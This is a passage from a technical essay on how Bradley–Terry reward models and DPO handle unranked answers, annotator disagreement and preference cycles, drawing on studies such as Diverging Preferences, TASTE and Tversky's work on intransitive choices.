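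A cycle rules out such a function because, as we saw with the boxes of ornaments, scores can't keep falling and return to where they started. Conversely, if there are no cycles and no ties, some answer must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats it until we came back to an answer we had already visited, which would complete a cycle. We can then give the unbeaten answer the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

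The theorem's assumptions rule out incompleteness from the start, which is why cycles look like the only obstacle. It assumes that every annotator strictly ranks all the answers and that no pair of answers splits the annotators exactly in half. Liu and colleagues defend the second assumption by noting that an odd number of annotators can't tie, and that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. Philosophers who believe in unranked options would deny that more precision always resolves a tie, since tasting the sorbet and the pie more carefully needn't produce a winner. Dropping the assumption wouldn't help much, because the definition requires nothing of an evenly split pair. A function could place the sorbet above all the versions of the pie, below them all or between them, and still count as capturing the votes.

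Matching the proportions of votes is harder than matching the majorities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry model can match the proportions if and only if each answer can be given a positive number h such that the odds of choosing y over z are h(y)/h(z). The odds must therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If annotators choose A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the model can match their votes only if they also choose A over C by 9 to 1.

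According to the same paper, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if a developer pairs an answer from a strong language model with an independent answer from a weak one and always records the strong model's answer as the winner. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of producing it to the weak model's. Nobody has to judge the answers, so a good fit is weak evidence that people's values form a complete ranking. It may only reflect how the developer assembled the pairs.

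When no scores fit the annotators' votes perfectly, training finds the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss also minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted proportions of votes, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They call this a projection of the votes onto the sets of proportions that scores can produce. A pair that never appears has zero weight, so the result gives no guarantee about pairs that developers discard.

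### What the closest fit does to an unranked answer

In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, let A+ be the blunt answer, A the same answer with a spelling mistake, and B the warm answer. Suppose annotators prefer A+ to A nine times out of ten, and split evenly between B and each of the blunt versions. We might expect these votes if B is unranked against both.

No scores can reproduce these odds. The odds of A+ over B and of B over A are both 1 to 1, so by the chain rule A+ and A should also split evenly, but the actual odds of A+ over A are 9 to 1.

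To find the closest fit when each pair appears equally often, set B's score at 0. The votes treat A+ and A as mirror images around B, so A+ gets some score d and A gets −d. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins, added up over its comparisons, equals its actual share. A+ wins 0.9 of its comparisons with A and 0.5 of those with B, which add up to 1.4. Writing σ(z) for the Bradley–Terry formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)), we need

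σ(2d) + σ(d) = 1.4

which gives d ≈ 0.576. The reward model predicts that people will choose A+ over B about 64 per cent of the time, B over A about 64 per cent and A+ over A about 76 per cent. It has weakened the one preference that the annotators shared and invented two that they didn't have.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges these differences. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(difference in scores/β), where β sets the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. If β is 0.1, it multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(5.76), or roughly 300.

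| Pair | Annotators' choices | Best-fitting prediction | Odds after training, if they start even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% | about 100,000 to 1 |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% | about 300 to 1 |
| B over A | 50% | 64% | about 300 to 1 |

The third row may be acceptable, since few people want a misspelt answer. The second row is more worrying, because a language model that starts out giving all three answers equally often ends up giving the blunt one more than 99 per cent of the time and almost never gives the warm one. Adding a misspelt copy of the blunt answer to the data caused this shift. If the data had contained only A+ and B, the reward model would have fit the even split exactly, and training would not have changed their odds.

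Even if the annotators' views stay the same, the size of the effect also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects. If A+ and A appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the trained model favours A+ over B by almost 19,000 to 1. If they appear together a tenth as often, the odds are about 4 to 1. A stronger penalty reduces the effect. With equal numbers of comparisons and β at 1, the odds are less than 2 to 1. A real training run may also stop well short of the ideal solution.

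There is some evidence that votes depart from a single score in this direction. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. They expected people to compare near-copies on the few details that differ, and so to judge between them more decisively than the models' overall scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 decisive contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, enough to raise a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent.

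This is much milder than the invented example, and it concerns models judged over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to one prompt. We can't tell from the votes whether each voter compares near-copies more sharply or whether different voters care about different things. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that this extends to reward models, but the hypothesis is plausible because developers often ask annotators to compare two answers from the same language model.

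### What it does to a cycle

Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by nine to one. Each answer wins 90% of the choices against one rival and 10% against the other, so the three have identical records. The closest fit gives them equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Training on these scores then leaves the starting odds between the answers unchanged, whatever the value of β.

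The reward model gives all three answers the same score despite the three strong preferences between them, just as it would if nobody had cared which answer they got. With the blunt and warm answers, it turned even splits into strong preferences. So we can't take equal scores as evidence of indifference, or a gap between scores as evidence of a preference.

When annotators' preferences form a cycle with unequal majorities, the best-fitting scores can differ between answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}. Annotators choose b over d 98 per cent of the time, d over c 94 per cent and c over b 64 per cent. If we average the log-odds for all the comparisons between the groups, weighted by how often the language model produces each answer, the result favours the first group. The best-fitting scores favour the second, so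 a developer who checked only the scores would conclude that annotators leaned the opposite way.

### Direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model itself contains an equivalent of the reward model's score. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Every answer has a score because the language model gives every answer a probability. DPO fits these scores with the Bradley–Terry loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that an implicit difference in rewards brings the same aggregation problems as an explicit one. In the example above, DPO with β at 0.1 would also end at about 300 to 1.

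DPO also requires a winner in every pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 trained only on pairs in which one answer was better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar answers. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping such pairs. They had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a near-tie, with the marginally better one marked as the winner. Adding the near-ties made the translations worse and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. A similar experiment on summaries gave the same result.

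They then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, that allow a tie as a third outcome, and could add tied pairs without the loss in quality. This removes a practical reason for discarding ties, but the model still has no way to represent unranked answers, because both formulas make a tie most likely when two scores are equal. If annotators mark the warm answer as tied with both blunt ones, training pulls all three scores together, while the votes against the misspelt answer push the two blunt answers' scores apart.

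### Is this a hard limit on AI?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that better data or algorithms can't solve the problem. He accepts Chang's view that some options are on a par. Machine learning, he says, needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. With such numbers, one outcome can only be ranked better than, worse than or equal to another. He concludes that an objective function can't represent a choice between options on a par, and that AI can't resolve one.

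Goodman adds a second argument, based on Chang's account of how people make these choices. Chang holds that when the reasons for two options run out, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason for choosing it. Before that, there may be no settled preference to discover. This would be a problem for the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching what they choose, because someone who picks the pie hasn't shown that they consider it at least as good as the sorbet.

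Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. It could apply the same rules to everyone or aim for similar results in both groups. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural fairness conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman thinks some of the competing definitions are on a par. He also thinks only people can commit to one of them, so leaving the decision to AI would be impossible and unconscionable.

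The first argument works against a single score per option, but it fails when Goodman applies it to machine learning in general. A system needs one number to measure its errors during training, but it doesn't have to give each option only one number. Drago and colleagues' method minimises a single loss, and from it learns several scores per option and a probability for each of four labels, including "incomparable". The fairness example is also weaker than it looks, because two definitions can conflict without being on a par. One might be better, or people might simply disagree. The point about commitment holds up better. If a preference doesn't exist until someone commits to it, more comparisons won't reveal it, whatever form the model takes. But this is a reason to leave the decision to the person concerned, and a system that could recognise such cases might do that.

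A defender of ordinary reward models can reply more simply that scores only have to predict choices. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the reward model can predict a probability near one half for each. A developer who wants to know where no answer is clearly better can look for those predictions.

This reply is partly right. When the reward model predicts exactly one half, training doesn't change the odds between the two answers, so a language model that gave both before will keep giving both, which seems sensible for unranked answers. But a prediction merely close to one half can still change the odds a lot. With β at 0.1, a prediction of 52 per cent more than doubles them, 55 per cent multiplies them by about 7, and 60 per cent by about 58. In the example of the blunt and warm answers, the reward model predicted 64 per cent for pairs that had split evenly, so a developer looking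 for predictions near one half could have missed them.

Even when a reward model correctly predicts that annotators will choose each answer half the time, the reason for the split is unclear. Annotators may have thought the answers equally good or impossible to rank, they may have had firm preferences that differed, or they may not have looked closely. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choice frequencies alone can't separate what annotators value from how attentive they were, and the Bradley–Terry model treats near-equal frequencies as near-equal rewards in either case. If annotators were careless, the remedy is better annotation, but if the answers are unranked, it might be better to show the user both.

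## What does disagreement among annotators show?

Annotators who disagree about two answers can each have a complete ranking, so a split among them doesn't show that the answers are unranked. The labels that developers normally collect don't show whether each annotator has a complete ranking.

### How often annotators disagree

Most public datasets give one label per pair, either because only one person judged it or because the developers combined several judgements. *Diverging Preferences* released the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs by giving both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers read each person's preference off the difference. (Scoring answers separately leaves no way to mark a pair as unranked.)

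The researchers called a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Cohen's kappa, an agreement measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

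Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compare images from four image generators. Agreement on their overall rankings was about 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement also depended on the question, and the signal was roughly twice as clear for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony.

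People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each annotator's scores for similar answers to similar prompts. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of such pairs in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. These figures may overstate the instability, because a small difference between two prompts can justify a different score. Still, some disagreement between annotators must come from people whose own answers would change on another day.

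### Do reward models register the split?

*Diverging Preferences* trained reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open language model, to see how they handle diverging pairs. For each dataset, it trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority's label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever answer it scored higher, so the lowest possible value is 0.5. "Agreed preference" means no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "strongly diverging" means annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

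| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All test pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

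The models favored one answer about as strongly on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Another type of reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, did slightly better. With majority labels, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 0.811 points on agreed pairs and 0.706 on diverging pairs, but 0.834 on strongly diverging ones.

A confident prediction on a diverging pair can be correct. If three out of four annotators choose the same answer, the right probability is 0.75. The model trained on all labels gave 0.663 to diverging pairs in MultiPref, which would be reasonable for a mixture of three-to-one and even splits. But it gave 0.669 to pairs on which nobody dissented, so a developer who searched for predictions near one half would find some of the ties and miss most of the disagreements.

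Language models used as judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner for 73.8 per cent of diverging pairs, 73.1 per cent of agreed preferences and 42.6 per cent of agreed ties. Naming a winner when annotators disagree can penalise a cautious model. On 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts that the researchers found in WildBench, a test of chatbots, one model complied and another refused, and WildBench's judge favoured the complying answer every time.

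### Scores with a spread

*Diverging Preferences* proposes a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve's mean estimates how good annotators find the answer on average, and its standard deviation estimates how much they differ. For two answers A and B, the model computes a curve for the difference in their rewards. The area under that curve between −0.5 and 0.5 is the probability of a tie, the areas from 0.5 to 1.5 on either side of zero are the probabilities of a slight preference for one answer or the other, and the areas beyond 1.5 are the probabilities of a significant preference. Training moves these probabilities toward the proportion of annotators who chose each label.

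To find divided pairs, the researchers computed

|μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B))

where λ is a weight that they tuned on separate data. A low value means that the averages are close compared with the spread of opinion. They measured success by AUROC, which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the distributional model reached 0.615 and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model 0.458, a gain of 0.16. On HelpSteer2 the same design reached 0.582 against 0.482, and a version that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648. The bell-curve model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary one did.

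An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, since the model puts the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten. The spread also doesn't explain the disagreement, because two groups of annotators with firm, opposite views could produce the same wide spread as annotators who all find the answers hard to compare. And a developer who trains on the means ends up with a complete ranking again.

### Are equally good answers given equal scores?

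The Ties set in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is bigger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

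In 2025, the leading models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100. The best versions of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored between 49 and 88, depending on the starting model and the data. Arbitrary preferences between right answers were therefore fairly small in many reward models, but not in some others.

A model can pass this test while giving correct answers different scores. Suppose it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.5 and the best wrong answer −1.0. It passes because the gap of 2.5 between "green" and the wrong answer is larger than the spread of 0.5 between "red" and "green". But with the penalty strength β at 0.1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by exp(5), or about 150. Judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 do produce real ties, often giving several answers the same rating, but Malik and colleagues attribute this to a lack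 of fine distinctions.

The rainbow answers are also equally good rather than unranked. A misspelt "green" would be worse than both "red" and a correctly spelt "green". A reward model could therefore get a perfect score on Ties without being able to represent an unranked pair.

### What votes can't distinguish

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little an anonymous forced choice reveals. Take the blunt and warm answers to the person panicking about a presentation. Saravanan and colleagues describe such a pair with three quantities:

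- μ is the crowd's net lean, which runs from −1 if everyone prefers the blunt answer to 1 if everyone prefers the warm one.
- τ measures how much individuals' own leanings differ from one another.
- α is the share of responses that would be "neither" if the form allowed it, whether because of a tie, a refusal or incomparability.

They assume that a forced choice turns each "neither" into a fair coin flip. The share of votes for the warm answer is then (1 + μ)/2, so the votes reveal μ. But they are compatible with any values of the other two that satisfy

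α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When annotators split evenly, μ is 0 whether everyone is wavering, half firmly prefer each answer, or everyone wanted to say "neither". A clear majority is ambiguous too. If 70 per cent choose the warm answer, μ is 0.4 and α could be anything from 0 to 0.6. At 0.6, 40 per cent of the responses are real preferences for the warm answer, and the other 60 per cent are coin flips that divide evenly.

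Collecting more anonymous votes doesn't help. Asking the same people again identifies τ, because two people disagree with each other more often than one person changes their answer, and the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. Letting annotators abstain identifies α. Using both methods still wouldn't isolate unranked answers, because α also counts ties and refusals. Identifying τ from repeated questions also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, because someone who chose arbitrarily and then repeated that choice from memory would look like someone with a firm view.

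A related problem arises when developers try to learn what types of annotator a crowd contains. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that one pairwise choice per person isn't enough. Suppose half the annotators like warmth exactly as much as the other half dislike it. If the first group's scores for two answers differ by z, the second group's differ by −z. The overall probability of choosing the first answer is

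½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), where σ is again the Bradley–Terry formula. This holds for every pair, so the crowd produces the same data as one in which nobody cares about warmth, however many people take part.

Asking people to choose the best of three answers can distinguish opposed groups from indifferent people. If one group scores a warm, a balanced and a blunt answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them in reverse, the formula extended to three options gives the warm and blunt answers about 44 per cent of the choices each and the balanced one about 12 per cent. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics showing that three-way choices can recover the whole mixture of types. It requires, among other things, that scores are weighted sums of known features and that the answers people see don't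 depend on their type. In a simulation with two opposed personalities, three-way choices raised prediction accuracy from 0.515 to 0.584 for one and from 0.550 to 0.584 for the other. Training with the types known gave 0.760 and 0.773, so much practical work remains despite the theorem.

A team at MIT proved in a 2026 paper that two-way comparisons can't reveal correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like independent films also tend to like foreign ones. Rankings of three options can, according to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*. Another solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model. Repeating the same comparison also has limits. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*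 (2026) constructs two populations that give the same distribution of repeated answers, although their average utilities rank the two options in opposite orders.

### Complete rankings that conflict

Complete rankings can easily produce a split vote. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values two answers at 6 and 1, and the other values them at 3 and 9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each answer gets almost exactly half of the votes, although every user has a strong preference.

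Adding an irrelevant answer distorts the ranking in this example too, as the misspelt answer did earlier. With only two answers, direct preference optimisation slightly favours the second. Adding a third answer, which both types value at 2 and neither likes best, makes it favour the first. So a change in a reward model's ranking after an irrelevant answer is added isn't evidence that any of the answers are unranked.

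Annotators who each have a complete ranking could also produce the votes on the blunt and warm answers. Suppose half the annotators rank the warm answer above both blunt versions and half rank it below both, while nine in ten of each group prefer the correctly spelt blunt version to the misspelt one. The vote between the warm answer and the blunt one is then evenly split whether or not the spelling is corrected. This looks like the pattern in the small-improvement argument, but no annotator has an unranked pair. Applying that test to a crowd's votes therefore can't show that anyone's options are unranked.

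Zhu and colleagues' data fit this picture of consistent people who disagree. For every prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of four images, and no designer's choices in the released data form a cycle. Only 24 of the 64 possible sets of six choices avoid a cycle, so random clicking would have produced many cycles. But the designers had to choose left or right each time, so the study couldn't have detected incomplete preferences. They also continued until their ranking was settled, which may have encouraged consistent preferences.

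### How much could be a conflict of values?

Votes do not show why annotators disagreed, so *Diverging Preferences* examined the pairs themselves and developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then checked the scheme by labelling 50 more pairs from each. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The table sorts the categories into four broader groups. The percentages are shares of diverging pairs and add up to about 160 because a pair can have several causes.

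| Group | Reported cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |
| Underspecified task | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Underspecified task | Refusal over the system's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Differing tastes | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Differing tastes | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Differing tastes | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
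| Differing tastes | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Possible value conflict | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Possible value conflict | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Possible value conflict | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Refusals based on a model's limited capabilities could fit in another category. They are grouped here with underspecified tasks because the example is a garbled sum, which one answer declines to evaluate and the other tries to interpret.

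Annotators disagree mostly because their tastes differ. For example, one prefers a 356-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another prefers a 53-word answer. *Diverging Preferences* concludes that more than 75 per cent of disagreements involve such individual preferences or different readings of the prompt, and that treating dissent as noise is therefore a mistake. The second claim needs some caution, because a difference in length is a plausible reason for a split but doesn't show that the same annotators would make the same choices next week.

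Because the labels overlap, they give only a range for the share of possible value conflicts. In MultiPref, the three categories cover between 20 and 41 per cent of diverging pairs, or 8 to 16 per cent of all pairs. However, two refusals may differ only in tone, and counting safety alone lowers the figure to about 6 per cent of all pairs. In HelpSteer2, possible value conflicts make up at most 4 per cent of diverging pairs, or 1 per cent of the whole dataset. The share may be zero, because the pairs in which one answer refuses could be the same ones that involve the system's capabilities.

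These shares depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmful requests, but many others ask for things like recipes and explanations. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues chose prompts on which Malaysians' cultural, religious or regional backgrounds might matter. For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants marked three answers as acceptable or not. A majority accepted more than one answer for 79 per cent of prompts. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

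The 79 per cent is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted about 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. Also, someone who accepts two answers may well think one is better.

People's values can also conflict when each person ranks all the options. One MultiPref prompt asks about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. An annotator who thinks physical discipline is never acceptable will firmly prefer the answer that rejects the idea, while another may just as firmly prefer the one that lists methods. But differences in taste may hide unranked pairs, as Chang's example of sorbet and pie suggests.

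*Diverging Preferences* leaves out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference. Some of those pairs may be unranked, so diverging pairs may not be the best place to look for unranked ones. In the paper's MultiPref test set, a majority of annotators reported a tie on 141 of the 500 pairs.

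## How common are preference cycles, and what do they show?

Preference cycles have different causes in one person's choices, in majority votes and in the judgements of language models, and none of these causes has to involve unranked options. Cycles still seem harder to explain without unranked options than split votes do, because no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A vote can split even when every annotator has a complete ranking.

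### Cycles in one person's choices

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, reports the best-known experiments on individual cycles. In one, Harvard students chose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by another 1 in 24 and cut the prize by another 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Students saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers.

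Tversky expected participants to overlook the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. The difference between the first gamble and the last is easy to see, so he expected them to choose the better chance there. Someone who chooses this way prefers each gamble to the next one in the series, but prefers the last to the first.

Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices leaned toward a cycle. Each then chose between the options in every pair 20 times, and most showed the predicted pattern. This is good evidence about how a cycle can arise, but not about how common cycles are, because Tversky had already left out the students who seemed least likely to produce one.

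Later researchers questioned even these results. Tversky's criterion was that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also choose A over C at least half the time. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with a more accurate statistical test and found that only one of the eight students had clearly violated it.

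Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected to the criterion itself in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose a person's ranking varies among three orders, each equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the time, this person chooses A over B, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. The totals form a cycle, although the person's preferences are never cyclic on any one occasion.

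They therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from any mixture of consistent rankings. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over any mixture of rankings gives

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the cycle in the other direction. In the example, the sum is exactly 2, which the limit allows. If a person chose A over B, B over C and C over A nine times in ten each, the sum would be 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could explain it. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that data from many studies designed to produce cycles, including Tversky's, were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

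A person with some cyclic preferences could still pass a test for transitivity, so passing is only weak evidence of transitive preferences. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2023), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani tried to separate real cycles from random error, using the fact that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Among the cycles for which their method could reveal the underlying preferences, 19 per cent in one dataset and 14 per cent in another were genuine. So some people probably have cyclic preferences, but most observed cycles need another explanation. Much of this research used gambles, and people who compare long pieces of text may behave differently.

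### Cycles in majority votes

A group can produce a cycle even if all its members are perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank a blunt, a warm and a joking answer to the user who is panicking about a presentation:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Blunt | Warm | Joking |
| Ben | Warm | Joking | Blunt |
| Carla | Joking | Blunt | Warm |

Ann ranks the blunt answer first, the warm one second and the joking one third. Ben's order is warm, joking, blunt, and Carla's is joking, blunt, warm. By votes of 2 to 1, these three annotators prefer blunt to warm, warm to joking, and joking to blunt, which forms a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, so a cycle of majorities is called a Condorcet cycle. The cycle is not evidence that any annotator has unranked options, because all three have complete rankings.

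The inequality above also applies to groups. If every annotator has a ranking and judges all three pairs, the three majorities in a cycle can't average more than two-thirds. A higher average would mean that some annotators had chosen in cycles themselves. That conclusion doesn't follow if different people judged different pairs, as often happens when developers collect comparisons.

How likely is a majority cycle? Liu and colleagues, who proved that scores can match majority preferences only if there is no cycle, also gave a bound on its probability. With at least three annotators and n answers, where n is at least 3,

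P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences accurately with high probability.

The bound assumes that each annotator strictly ranks all the answers, independently of the other annotators. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. A more general version gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks from the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many answers there are, so no answer can become overwhelmingly better than the rest. In this version, the bound's constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators. The theorem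 doesn't give the constants' values, so it provides no figure for the handful of answers that annotators usually compare.

Even when a collection of answers is nearly certain to contain a cycle, most sets of three within it may not. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each rank ten answers at random. Any three of those answers form a cycle only if Ben and Carla hold the two rotated versions of Ann's ranking of them, one each. That happens in 2 of the 36 possible combinations of Ben's and Carla's rankings, or about 5.6 per cent. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so we would expect only six or seven to form cycles. Liu and colleagues show that, when there are no ties, any longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking sets of three is enough to detect a cycle.

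A cycle also doesn't always affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote. A developer who wanted only the most popular answer could ignore that cycle. But under the random-ranking assumptions, the chance that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of answers grows.

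Real annotators mostly agree that an accurate answer beats a garbled one, which makes cycles rarer than if they ranked at random. Cycles also require a particular kind of disagreement. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if options lie along one scale, such as from blunt to warm, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle. With three answers on such a scale, nobody would rank the middle one last. But Ann, Ben and Carla each rank a different answer last, so one of them must rank the middle answer last, whichever it is. If the joking answer is in the middle, for example, Ann ranks it last, so she must care about more than warmth.

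### What the designers' rankings show

Many datasets contain only two answers per prompt, which makes a cycle impossible to observe. Cycles can be observed in Zhu and colleagues' TASTE dataset because five designers ranked the same four images for each prompt. The dataset covers nine criteria with 80 prompts each. The majority preferences contained a cycle on 84 of the 720 prompts, or just under 12 per cent, and the rate ranged from 6.2 to 15.0 per cent depending on the criterion. Five designers who ranked at random would have produced a cycle on 21.1 per cent of prompts.

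Cycles were least common when designers judged whether the text in an image matched the prompt, and most common for overall preference and spatial accuracy. In samples from other datasets, also with five people ranking four items, majority cycles occurred in 10.7 per cent of samples for sushi, 14.6 per cent for films and 6.0 per cent for photo-style images. Majority cycles therefore seem fairly common in matters of taste, though less common than chance would produce. When the nine design criteria were tested individually, only four had rates significantly below the random rate.

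The low rates don't rule out factions of designers with consistent but incompatible tastes, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do. If four designers share one ranking and the fifth has exactly the reverse, the majority always follows the four and never forms a cycle. Their average agreement would also be positive, at 0.2 on the measure the researchers used (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones). The averages for the nine criteria ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, which is compatible with such a faction, though there may not be one.

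The absence of cycles in the individual designers' choices is suspicious, given that there are 3,600 sets of six choices, one for each designer and prompt. Suppose a designer had a firm ranking of four images but clicked the wrong one in 1 per cent of comparisons. If the two images are next to each other in the ranking, a wrong click just swaps their places, but a wrong click on any other pair creates a cycle. Three of the six pairs are not neighbours, so we would expect a cycle in nearly 3 per cent of the sets, or about 100. People are more likely to confuse neighbouring images, which would lower that number, but probably not to zero.

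The collection interface may have removed any cycles in individual designers' choices, since designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled. It could have guaranteed a consistent ranking by filling in the last comparison from earlier ones or by letting designers revise their answers, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether it did either. They report that the pairwise choices contained no cycles even before they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to convert each set into a ranking, a step that would have hidden any. Without knowing how the interface worked, we can't treat TASTE as evidence that individuals rarely choose in cycles. The evidence for majority cycles is stronger, because an interface that made each designer consistent would not make the group consistent.

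### Cycles in language models' judgements

Developers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, and their labels can end up in training data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that three popular models produced cycles at quite different rates when judging long answers to questions. The paper's dataset holds 1.3 million human preferences, but the cycles came from the models' judgments.

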